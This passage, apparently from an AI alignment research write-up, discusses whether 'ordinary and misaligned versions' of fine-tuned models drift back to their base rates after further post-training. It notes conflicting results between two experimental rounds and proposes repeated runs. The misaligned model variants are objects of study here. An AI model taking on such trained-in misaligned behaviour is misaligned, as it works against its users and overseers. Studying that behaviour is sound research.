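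This result may not be stable. In an earlier round of the experiments, which used about 120 million tokens of similar data and slightly different models, the ordinary and misaligned versions did return to roughly their base rates. The later round was larger, so it deserves more weight, but nobody has explained why the results differed. Repeating both rounds from the same starting models, with several runs of each, would show whether drift depends on the amount of post-training or is mostly noise.
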